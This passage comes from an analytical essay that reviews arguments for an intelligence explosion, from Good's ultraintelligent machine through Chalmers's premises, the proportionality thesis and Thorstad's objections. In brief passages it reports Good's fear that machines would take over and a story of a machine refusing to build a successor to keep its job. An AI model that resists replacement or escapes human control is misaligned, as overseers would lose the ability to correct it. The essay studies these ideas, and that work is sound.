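The insiders' experience depends on how they use the extra computing power. If it speeds up their minds and their surroundings equally, they notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If it creates more minds, each individual stays about as intelligent as before, although the society might become more capable. If it speeds up only the minds, each has longer to think between events and should make better decisions. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, and asks whether one has really happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience it.

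His conclusion is plausible for a sealed virtual world, but AI laboratories give their systems problems whose answers outsiders can check. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a person can test a program by running it, even if they could never have written it. If AI systems suddenly began to solve far harder problems of this kind, outsiders would have good evidence of an explosion even if they could not follow the systems' reasoning.

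Hutter's thought experiment is a stronger objection to definitions based on unpredictability, because they are incomplete unless they specify who is predicting. Kurzweil specifies unenhanced humans. Kelly thinks that people living through such a change would find it smooth, much as the first speakers of a language never noticed the day they began to talk.

The table shows only what each notion requires, and authors often predict more than that. Kurzweil, for example, predicts human-level AI but does not include it in his definition.

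| Notion | AGI | Self-improvement | Great speed | Infinity | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity (Kurzweil) | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Singularity (Vinge) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singularity, loose sense (Chalmers) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singularity or intelligence explosion, moderate sense (Chalmers) | Yes, in Good's version | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Singularity, strict sense (Chalmers) | Reached on the way | Not by definition | Yes | Yes | No |
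| Intelligence explosion (Cunningham and colleagues) | No | Not by definition | Yes | Yes | No |

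## Good's argument from the ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described an intelligence explosion six years before the 1965 paper that made the idea famous. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is "good enough", people can use it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. He imagined that the first such machine might cost $100 million, and that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work.

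In 1959 Good did not say how this machine would compare with a person. It could be very bad at law or conversation, as long as it could design a better machine. He therefore assumed the ability that an intelligence explosion requires, and gave no reason to think that an AGI would have it. In 1965 he tried to derive that ability from a general superiority over people.

### The argument in steps

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument that follows takes him one sentence. Set out in steps, it runs:

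1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is true by definition and the second is hard to deny. The third is ambiguous, because the first two imply only that the machine would be better than people at designing machines, whereas an explosion requires it to design something better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap by arguing that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since the machine is a better designer than people are, it could design a machine better than any of theirs, including itself.

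Good's argument works only if a better design exists. A chess grandmaster is better at games than a ten-year-old, but both can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the grandmaster's extra skill doesn't help there. The assumption seems safe for the first ultraintelligent machine, since the first working version of a technology is rarely the best possible.

The fourth step follows from the third only with several more assumptions that Good left unstated. One is that what could happen will happen, which holds unless one of Chalmers's defeaters, such as a lack of motive, prevents it. Good did briefly consider motive. In a science-fiction story he had read, a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good replied that even such a selfish machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

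Good's argument also requires better machines to be better designers. His definition guarantees that the first ultraintelligent machine is better than people at design, but not that the second is better than the first. The second might be better at medicine and mathematics and no better at designing machines. This gap in the argument is fairly easy to close, because whoever commissions the second machine can ask for design ability in particular.

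The process then has to repeat, because one improved successor is not an explosion. The series can continue as long as each machine can build a better designer than itself, but it ends at the first machine that can't.

Finally, the series has to be fast, since one in which each machine took fifty years to design the next would still satisfy all four numbered steps. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, used "explosive" to mean far faster than anything that had happened before in any science. One reason to expect such speed, according to Chalmers, is that machines above the human level would probably run on hardware much faster than the brain. Ray Solomonoff built a model on a similar idea in 1985, in which each step is shorter than the last.

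Good had offered a different reason in 1959. He thought that an artificial brain would be of little use until it was close to a "critical size", so the interval between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones would be very short. This has turned out to be wrong, because AI systems have been useful for years while remaining worse than people at many things. Good would probably have been relieved, because he wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

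### The bridge from an ordinary mind

Good's 1965 argument starts from a machine that already far surpasses every person who has ever lived. An AGI that matches a typical person falls well short of that. Even if all four steps of the argument are sound, we can't infer from them what follows AGI unless we also have reason to think that AGI would lead to an ultraintelligent machine.

Good linked what is now called AGI to ultraintelligence in a reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if someone could build one, a machine costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

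The 1965 paper gives no calculation for that figure. Good came closest to justifying it in the 1962 essay, where he observed that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. He inferred that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but that a "further small percentage increase in cost" would be enough for a baby Newton, or better.

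Good also explained why people are not cleverer than they are. Nerve cells may already be as small as they can be without their signals becoming too noisy, and a much larger head would make people top-heavy. Computers don't have these bodily limits, which is a good reason to doubt that machines would get stuck at the level of an ordinary person.

The example of Newton is much weaker support for the claim that doubling the cost would be enough. Newton's brain was not two ordinary brains joined together, and although money buys more components, someone still has to know how to arrange them. An ultraintelligent machine would also have to be far better than Newton. Good may have raised his estimate from a "small percentage" in 1962 to "double" for that reason, but both figures are guesses. His wording therefore supports, at most, the claim that an explosion after AGI is "fairly probable", because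 his "unquestionably" applies only once an ultraintelligent machine exists.

In 1962 Good had proposed starting the explosion with a less intelligent machine, one at Newton's level. He would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it for a design that was larger and far more economical. This version requires a smaller step from AGI to the machine that starts the explosion, but it assumes that a machine as good as one genius could improve on a design that may have taken many people to produce.

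### One machine against a research community

The same difficulty affects the 1965 argument, because its definition compares the machine with "any man", and no one designs advanced AI alone. Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that new technology comes from a large system of tools in which human ingenuity is just one component. Computers already contribute calculations that no person could do.

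Suppose that a laboratory of a thousand people, with all their computers, builds the first ultraintelligent machine. By Good's definition, the machine is a better designer than any one of them. That doesn't make it better than all of them working together, just as the world's fastest sprinter would lose over 400 metres to a relay team of four slightly slower runners. Chalmers's way of filling the gap in the third step then fails, because it requires the machine to be a better designer than the whole laboratory.

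The AI researcher François Chollet makes a more extreme version. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters (2018), he points out that out of billions of human brains, not one has designed an intelligence greater than itself, and concludes that no single brain can. But almost all of these people lived before computers existed, and very few of the rest have tried. The same reasoning in 1902 would have led to the false conclusion that people could not build aeroplanes. Chollet's observation does support the narrower point that a brilliant mind achieves little in this field without tools and colleagues.

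The most direct reply is that the machine can be copied. If it surpasses every person at that person's own job, its owners can put a copy in each of the thousand jobs, with the same tools and computers. A laboratory of copies should then outperform the original laboratory. Good also expected machines to communicate faster than human committees, which have to use "the slow medium of speech". He thought that if the machines were linked tightly enough, whether they counted as one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

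This reply depends on the copies being affordable. At the price Good suggested in 1959, a thousand machines would have cost $100 billion. Cost is less of an obstacle now that developers can copy a trained model. The copies also have to work well together, and training them for different jobs should make them less likely to get stuck in the same places. Good mentioned that a brain above a certain size might face "insuperable problems of organisation", as some businesses and countries do. He preferred his anatomical explanation of why human brains had stopped growing, but that explanation has no bearing on how well a thousand machines would cooperate.

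On balance the reply saves the argument, but it makes the first step more demanding. Surpassing the human designers would take a whole population of machines, with a laboratory's worth of computing power to run on, rather than a single prototype.

Vinding's second point, which copying does not rebut, is that large organisations already out-think any individual and improve their own tools, yet none has undergone an intelligence explosion. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the chip-maker Intel as a self-improving superintelligence. Intel's engineers designed new chips on computers that used the company's faster chips, but its percentage growth slowed as it got bigger.

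However, the faster chips in Intel's loop improved the engineers' simulations without making the engineers think faster. Good's machines would replace the engineers as well. Vinding anticipates this objection and argues that even a million times as many agents working on software would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as the production of hardware and energy. If thinking takes half the time needed to bring out a new chip, infinitely fast thinkers would only halve that time.

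He goes too far in concluding that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. The bottlenecks he describes clearly apply to improvements that need new factories and power stations, but a better algorithm can run on existing computers. If better algorithms alone could take AI far beyond the human level, an intelligence explosion could happen before an economic one.

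### Improvements that shrink

Even if machines are better at designing machines than the laboratory that built them, each one may improve on the last by less and less. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the successors of the first ultraintelligent machine followed this pattern, every machine would design a better one, but none would ever be more than about 21% better than the first.

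Good's argument, as he wrote it, has a serious flaw. Its first three steps can be true of every generation, and the process can repeat without end, without producing an explosion. Each generation has to be better by enough, and Good never says how much is enough. Chalmers later made the missing assumption explicit as the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Judging whether the thesis is true requires evidence about diminishing returns that Good did not have.

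Good admitted in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He thought this unlikely, and added that any ceiling might last only until specially bred human geniuses worked on the problem. His request for a "far more economical and larger machine" suggests a better reply. If each design is cheaper to build than the last, the same money buys a larger machine, so progress does not depend entirely on finding cleverer ideas. But larger machines need more hardware and energy, so Vinding's bottlenecks apply again.

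Shrinking gains are also less of a problem for Good than for most people who use his argument. He defines his first machine as far beyond every human being, so it would far surpass people even if its successors hardly improved on it. Someone who starts from AGI can't assume that lead. If an AI at the level of a typical person could improve by only 21% in total, it might never overtake the best human researchers.

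### Forecasts and the condition of docility

Good expected all this soon. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 his guess was 1978. In the 1965 paper he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to appear within the twentieth century, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) he still expected one within a few decades.

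These failures do not refute Good's argument, which is about what would happen if someone built such a machine. They do count against his judgement of how hard the first one would be to build, and the claim about doubling the cost relies on the same kind of judgement. His predictions about the machine's design were more accurate. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, and to be highly skilled with language. The leading AI models of 2026 fit that description, although they do not use the tiny radio transmitters he proposed for connecting the neurons.

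Good's best-known sentence calls the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention" that people will ever need to make, as long as it is docile enough to explain how they can control it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the sentence usually leave out this condition. The intelligence explosion does not depend on the condition, because a machine that was not docile could still design better machines. The claim about the last invention does depend on it, because people facing such a machine might urgently need further inventions of their own.

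Good was unsure whether an ultraintelligent machine would do more good than harm. Another writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion or more to the world, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. In 1998, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He wrote this in a biographical note that Barrat later found among his papers.

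## Chalmers's argument from human-level AI to superintelligence

Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses every person, and he could only guess how hard it would be to reach that level from a machine of ordinary ability. Chalmers's 2010 argument starts from a machine about as intelligent as an average person. He set it out in numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

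### The premises and their time limits

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI", in his special sense, is at least as intelligent as an average human, which makes it roughly the same as AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so nothing depends on whether the machines are conscious. The argument runs:

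1. Equivalence premise: people will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension premise: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification premise: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Conclusion: AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" means these periods combined. Defeaters include a war, a ban or a lack of motive.

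Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, meaning simulate it closely enough to approximate its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can use foresight, should produce it much faster. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades.

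Anyone who asks what AGI implies can take the equivalence premise for granted. The extension premise connects AGI to machines that surpass every person, and the amplification premise connects those machines to superintelligence.

Chalmers allows decades for each step. He chose "within decades" to be cautious, and thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. If AGI arrived in 2026, AI+ in 2056 and AI++ in 2090, both steps would fall within this limit, but few people would call that an explosion. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that superintelligence follows AGI within a lifetime or so, and a faster rise needs separate support.

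### From AGI to AI+ by an extendible method

Chalmers first supports the extension premise by observing that new technology soon makes any computing product obsolete, and that the same should be true of AI. He then calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. His main argument is that if an extendible method produces the first AI, people will soon be able to extend the method, and the result will be AI+.

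Not every method of creating human-level intelligence is extendible. Human reproduction is one example, because, as Chalmers points out, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may have the same limitation. Once an emulation behaves like the person whose brain it copies, a more accurate one will behave more like that person but won't be more intelligent. But Chalmers expects emulation to lead to extendible methods. People could run the emulated brains on faster hardware, set large groups of them to work on AI, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works.

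The definition of "extendible" does not quite complete the argument, although Chalmers says that the rest follows immediately from it. The definition guarantees a system more intelligent than the last one, but AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent human, and the first AI may only match the average one. An improvement that took a machine from the 50th percentile of people to the 60th would extend the method without producing AI+. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers wrote that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough here. That is true only if the distance from an average person to a genius is small for a machine. Good similarly guessed that a machine with the potential of Newton would cost only slightly more than one with the potential of an ordinary baby.

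Machine learning seems to fit the definition well. Chalmers expected that if it produced AI, people could soon improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Developers have since done both many times, and GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues.

It is less clear whether people can extend machine learning *easily*. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, discusses scaling laws, which relate a model's error on test data to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. These are power laws, so each halving of the error multiplies the effort required by the same factor. If one halving took a thousand times the computing power, two would take a million times. But test error is not the same as intelligence, and a small fall in error may bring a large gain in ability. Better algorithms can also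 reduce the effort required.

Another doubt is that a model trained to imitate human writing might not become more capable than the people it imitates. Developers avoid this limit in mathematics and programming by rewarding models for answers that a computer verifies as correct. This method may be harder to extend to subjects where nobody can reliably tell when an answer is better than the best human one.

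Shanahan (2012) defines AI+ more strictly than Chalmers does, requiring a cognitive sophistication that nobody could achieve simply by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. Much recent progress has come from training larger networks. That progress might bring Shanahan's AI+ closer, but only if size gives the networks new ways of thinking. Chalmers excludes only gains in speed, so a larger network meets his definition if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.

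Someone who denies the extension premise outright has to explain why progress would stop between the average person and the best one. Chalmers considers three possible reasons: human intelligence may be close to the maximum, there may be no easy way to get from minds like ours to more intelligent ones, or our ability to create intelligence may happen to stop at the human level. He finds none of them very plausible. Since AI already surpasses people at many separate tasks, a barrier at exactly the human level would be a strange coincidence.

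### The amplification argument as an induction

The amplification premise develops Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction. An induction works like a row of dominoes, which all fall if the first one falls and each one knocks over the next. Chalmers labels the first AI+ as AI₁ and its creator, which may be human, as AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta).

1. AI₁ exists and is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ.
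2. Whenever a system is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ, it can create something at least δ more intelligent than anything its creator could create.
3. AI₀ was able to create AI₁, because it did. So AI₁ can create something at least δ more intelligent than AI₁ itself.
4. Absent defeaters, AI₁ uses this ability, and the result is AI₂.
5. The same reasoning takes AI₂ to AI₃, AI₃ to AI₄, and so on.
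6. Enough of these steps add up to AI++.

The second step is the proportionality thesis, the assumption that Good left unstated. The argument relies on it to get from each generation of AI to the next, and almost everything else follows from definitions and logic. Chalmers first states the thesis for every increase in intelligence, which is more than he needs. He allows that it might apply only to one type of system, one value of δ, or the first hundred generations.

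A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley showed how much depends on it by parodying Good's argument. In Chalmers's retelling, a "superteacher" is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but nobody expects a teaching explosion.

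Chalmers suggests two reasons why the argument fails for teachers. We may not be able to train a superteacher by extending the methods that train ordinary ones. And a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, because the pupils' brains limit what they can absorb. AI design may well be different, since a designer can give a machine more memory and computing power, while a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have. But this claim about AI design needs its own evidence.

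### How much the gains can shrink

If δ is a fixed percentage and superintelligence requires a fixed multiple of human intelligence, we can calculate how many generations are needed. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold increase as an example. With a gain of 10% per generation, intelligence after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ times its starting value, which first exceeds 100 after 49 generations. This would take 49 years if each generation took a year, or about four years if each took a month.

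Every series in the table starts with a gain of 10%. If each later gain is half the one before, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the total gain levels off at about 21%. Between these extremes, a small change in how fast the gains shrink can determine the outcome.

| Size of each gain compared with the last | Final level compared with the start | Generations to a hundredfold rise |
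|---|---|---|
| The same | No limit | 49 |
| 99% | About 17,000 times | 65 |
| 98% | About 130 times | 144 |
| 90% | About 2.7 times | Never |
| 50% | About 1.2 times | Never |

The proportionality thesis can therefore be slightly false without stopping the rise to superintelligence, but the margin is small. If each gain were 97% as large as the last, the series would level off at about 26 times the starting value. Someone who observed only the first few generations could hardly tell 97% from 99%.

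These calculations assume a scale on which percentages of intelligence make sense. Chalmers admits that if the argument succeeds on one scale, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. Suppose that the first AI+ scores 100 on some test and each generation scores 10% more, so that AI₅₀ scores about 10,700. A logarithmic scale could instead add one point each time the original score multiplies by ten. On that scale, the same machines score 2 and just over 4. The hundredfold rise becomes a twofold one, and each generation's percentage gain is smaller than the last. Hutter's chess example shows that rescaling can also turn a bounded rise into an infinite one.

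Chalmers replies that the argument should use only scales that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence. This only partly helps, because most people would agree that Einstein was more intelligent than the average physicist, but nobody has an intuition about whether he was 10% or 300% more intelligent. IQ scores do not measure this either. They show how people rank against others, so someone with an IQ of 150 is not 50% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

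Changing the scale used to measure intelligence cannot change what the machines can do. If AI₅₀ could solve in an afternoon what the whole scientific community could not solve in a decade, it would hardly matter whether its score had doubled or risen a hundredfold. The proportionality thesis is testable only if the scale is tied to such achievements.

### An explosion without "intelligence"

Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing. In *The Singularity, Again*, Brown describes a seminar at which the philosopher Ned Block suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that won't explode. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be distorted by their own point of view. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion on it would still matter enormously.

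Chalmers's more thorough answer is a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. His example is programming ability. H is any capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. It might be some kind of reasoning.

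Chalmers writes G′ for the highest G that a system can produce in another system. Suppose that human programmers have a G of 100 and can create a system with a G of 110, so their G′ is 110. The new system's G is 10% higher than the programmers' G. If G is self-amplifying, the system's G′ must also be at least 10% higher than the programmers' G′, or at least 121. The system can therefore create a successor with a G of 121, whose own G′ is at least 133, and so on. The calculation only requires the machines to be good at programming, so even a system well below the human level overall could start the series if its G were high enough.

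H can grow more slowly than G, as long as any level of H, however high, comes with some sufficiently high level of G. If a hundredfold rise in H took a thousandfold rise in G, gains in G of 10% per generation would produce it in 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if H rose in proportion to G. The condition fails for any H with a ceiling, such as the ability to predict the toss of a fair coin, which no amount of programming ability will raise above 50% accuracy.

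Many of the capacities that matter most to people, such as doing science, winning wars, making peace or being happy, probably do not amplify themselves. They will explode only if linked to a capacity that does. Chalmers thinks such a link is more plausible for science than for happiness. But the link can be indirect, because a brilliant designer who is not happy may still be able to create happy systems.

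Chalmers's version improves on Good's and fits current AI, whose abilities are very uneven. It also answers Block's objection that intelligence may be a bag of tricks, because the ability to design better machines could grow explosively even if other abilities did not. The problem of scale remains, because whether increases are "proportionate" still depends on how one measures G. Programming ability that amplifies itself on one scale may not do so on a logarithmic one.

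The link between G and H also needs evidence in each case. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI intelligence should not be treated as a single linear quantity, and that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broad abilities beyond it. If that is right, programming ability could explode while other abilities lagged far behind, at least until the machines began improving those too.

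### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers condenses the argument into a formula: "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Each part of it can fail.

**Structural obstacles** would prevent any interesting capacity from amplifying itself. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above the human level, humans might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or each gain in intelligence might be smaller than the last. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit, and he regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of the three obstacles.

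Chalmers also considers whether a series of small improvements might get stuck. Designers who make only small changes could reach a machine that every small change makes worse, even if a very different design would be better. Chalmers replies that machines can vary in an enormous number of ways, so some small change is still likely to improve the machine. Designers can also switch to a very different design that looks promising.

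**Correlation obstacles** would leave a self-amplifying capacity without useful connections to other capacities. For example, programs might keep getting better at writing programs without making progress in medicine or politics. Chalmers thinks it is an open question how strong these connections are, but he suspects that enough of them exist to make an explosion interesting.

**Manifestation obstacles** are the defeaters, which Chalmers divides into unfavourable situations, such as disasters and shortages, and motives, such as a decision by people or machines not to continue. He considers motives the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen. He concedes that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he expects energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

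The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk. In an article on the website of the technology think tank IEET, he complained that the clause about defeaters reduces the argument to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". He said that Chalmers, when asked, had counted as a defeater almost any obstacle that people or nature could present to AI. That would be a fair objection to the talk, but the published paper includes the classification that Pigliucci found missing. Under that classification, diminishing returns are a structural obstacle, so they count against the argument itself.

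### The replies of 2012

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two special issues to Chalmers's paper in 2012. Of the 26 contributions, Chalmers counted about four that considered a singularity likely, about eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven that rejected the idea wholeheartedly. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the guest editor's opening essay, matches many of the critics to the premises they dispute. The table combines Awret's account with Chalmers's own.

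| Critic | What the critic denies | Relevant if AGI already exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Greenfield, Heylighen, Plotnitsky | Equivalence | No |
| Aleksander | Equivalence and amplification | In part |
| McDermott | Extension and amplification | Yes |
| Bringsjord | Equivalence, or a later step to AI++ | Yes |
| Hanson | No premise, only the conclusion's importance | Yes |
| Prinz | That defeaters will be absent | In part |

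Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that people could reproduce human intelligence, because of the brain's biology, its dependence on a body and surroundings, or its complexity. Chalmers answered that designers can build a body and a culture into an AI if it needs them, and that two or three centuries should be enough to deal with the complexity. These objections are about whether AGI will arrive, so they don't help predict what would happen afterwards.

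Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary computers could never create AI++. They can carry out only certain kinds of calculation, however much time and memory they have, and they cannot create machines that go beyond those kinds. Chalmers replied that superintelligence does not require a new kind of calculation. As far as anyone has shown, mice, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same computational class, and there is no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of it. This reply seems decisive, because Bringsjord's objection works only if "intelligence" means something very different from what it usually means.

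The economist Robin Hanson accepted all three premises but found the conclusion too weak to be interesting. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and culture also develops, so he thought humanity would reach the predicted level of intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce AI+ levels of intelligence but nothing like the gap between a person and a mouse. Chalmers's reply succeeds, but Hanson still has a point about the time limits, since a conclusion that allows for centuries does little to show that there would be an explosion.

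**Prinz's dilemma.** Prinz thinks that the most serious problem is that human life may end long before a singularity. He also uses the simulation argument of the philosopher Nick Bostrom to challenge Chalmers from the other direction. As Chalmers reconstructs it, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. If a singularity is likely, superintelligent beings have probably come into existence already.
2. Such beings would create many simulated worlds, so simulated people would far outnumber unsimulated ones.
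3. We are therefore probably simulated ourselves, and a singularity has already happened outside our world.
4. Our creators would probably destroy us before we built a superintelligence that could threaten them.

Prinz concludes, in Awret's summary, that either we already live in such a simulation or the singularity will not happen, and that we are doomed in both cases. If he is right, we can predict a defeater.

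Chalmers has some sympathy for Bostrom's argument but disputes its last step. Superintelligent beings might run millions of simulations at once, as scientists leave programs running overnight, and look only at the statistics afterwards. They could take precautions against anything escaping, and Chalmers thinks an unobserved simulation would pose little danger to them, so they would have no particular reason to shut ours down when its inhabitants built a superintelligence.

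The dilemma also fits awkwardly with Prinz's views on consciousness. In the seminar that Brown describes, Prinz held that biology may be important for consciousness, and that we could never know whether a computer copy of a person was conscious. If simulated people are not conscious, then we are not simulated, because we are conscious, and the reasoning fails at its third step. Prinz can still use the dilemma against Chalmers, who thinks that computer copies of people would be conscious.

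Prinz's simpler objection is that disease, environmental destruction or weapons will probably kill everyone first. At the seminar he also suggested an alien attack, an experiment gone wrong and a depressed teenager with a miniature nuclear bomb. Chalmers was content to repeat that his conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters.

Prinz's objection is stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive. Over 300 years, a yearly extinction risk of about 0.23% makes extinction more likely than survival. If superintelligence followed AGI within 50 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 1.4%, six times as high, to have the same effect. The objection is therefore much stronger against Chalmers's whole argument, which allows centuries, than against the part that begins with AGI.

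Drew McDermott disputed extension and amplification, the premises that matter most once AGI exists. According to Awret, he argued that none of direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution is extendible, and that hardware breakthroughs are too irregular to rely on. Chalmers replied that no method has to be extendible without limit, because the extension premise needs only the short step to AI+, and more intelligent systems will then find new methods. Machine learning's progress since 2012 supports Chalmers on this point.

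McDermott also objected that a series of ever-smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, since every step in the series is at least as large as δ. That is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The definitions only describe what the next machine would have to be like. The proportionality thesis has to guarantee that somebody can build it, and if that thesis were false, the increases would shrink as McDermott described.

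Igor Aleksander thought that designing a system more intelligent than ourselves would require complete knowledge of how our own minds work. Developers have since built better models without fully understanding the human mind or the models. Aleksander also claimed that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design, which is the same challenge McDermott makes to the proportionality thesis.

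If the thesis fails, Chalmers relies instead on speed and numbers. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if it had no deeper insight than they did. The example is persuasive for work that consists mostly of thinking, but the Manhattan Project also had to build factories and refine uranium, which faster thinking could not have done in a second.

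Chalmers suspected that the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and said he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

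## Whether smarter systems are proportionately better at designing AI

Twelve years after Chalmers regretted that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, Thorstad argued directly against it. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve fast enough, and for long enough, to far surpass it. He claims that his five arguments put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion, not that they make one physically impossible.

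He begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, so an explosion needs a much higher rate that also lasts. High rates often don't last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but growth has since slowed. If this argument is sound, it shows only that the case for an explosion is unproven, not what AI will do.

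Whether the prediction is extraordinary depends on what one compares it with. In a comment under *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed to research suggesting that the world economy's percentage growth has risen over the very long run, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. A sceptic can point instead to productivity growth in advanced economies, which began to slow about fifty years ago, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*. Yudkowsky (2013) complained in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that people who argue from different sets of past cases end up insisting on their own set and refusing to debate further.

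### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. Fishers catch the gullible fish near the surface first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

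His most important figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which treats long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which means research productivity halved about every ten years over the 43 years to 2014. Chip density kept doubling because chip companies kept hiring more researchers.

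The same figure counts against an argument by Bostrom, who asked readers to suppose that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. That would mean machines become easier to improve as they get better. Thorstad points out that the effort was not constant, and the chip record suggests that improvement became harder.

If chips are a good guide to AI, a fixed number of researchers would keep making progress, but ever more slowly. In an explosion, however, the research force would grow as AI improved. In a blog post, Thorstad claimed that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace must slow even when AI does all the research. The same reader of *Summary* replied that this does not follow, and noted that the paper itself avoids the mistake. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability takes 50% more research than the one before, but also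 doubles the research that AI can do in a year. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the one before, it would take one and a half times as long.

Thorstad says that new ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first, whoever does the research, so replacing human researchers with AI cannot prevent it. He is right about that, but it leaves open whether ideas become harder to find faster than research capacity grows.

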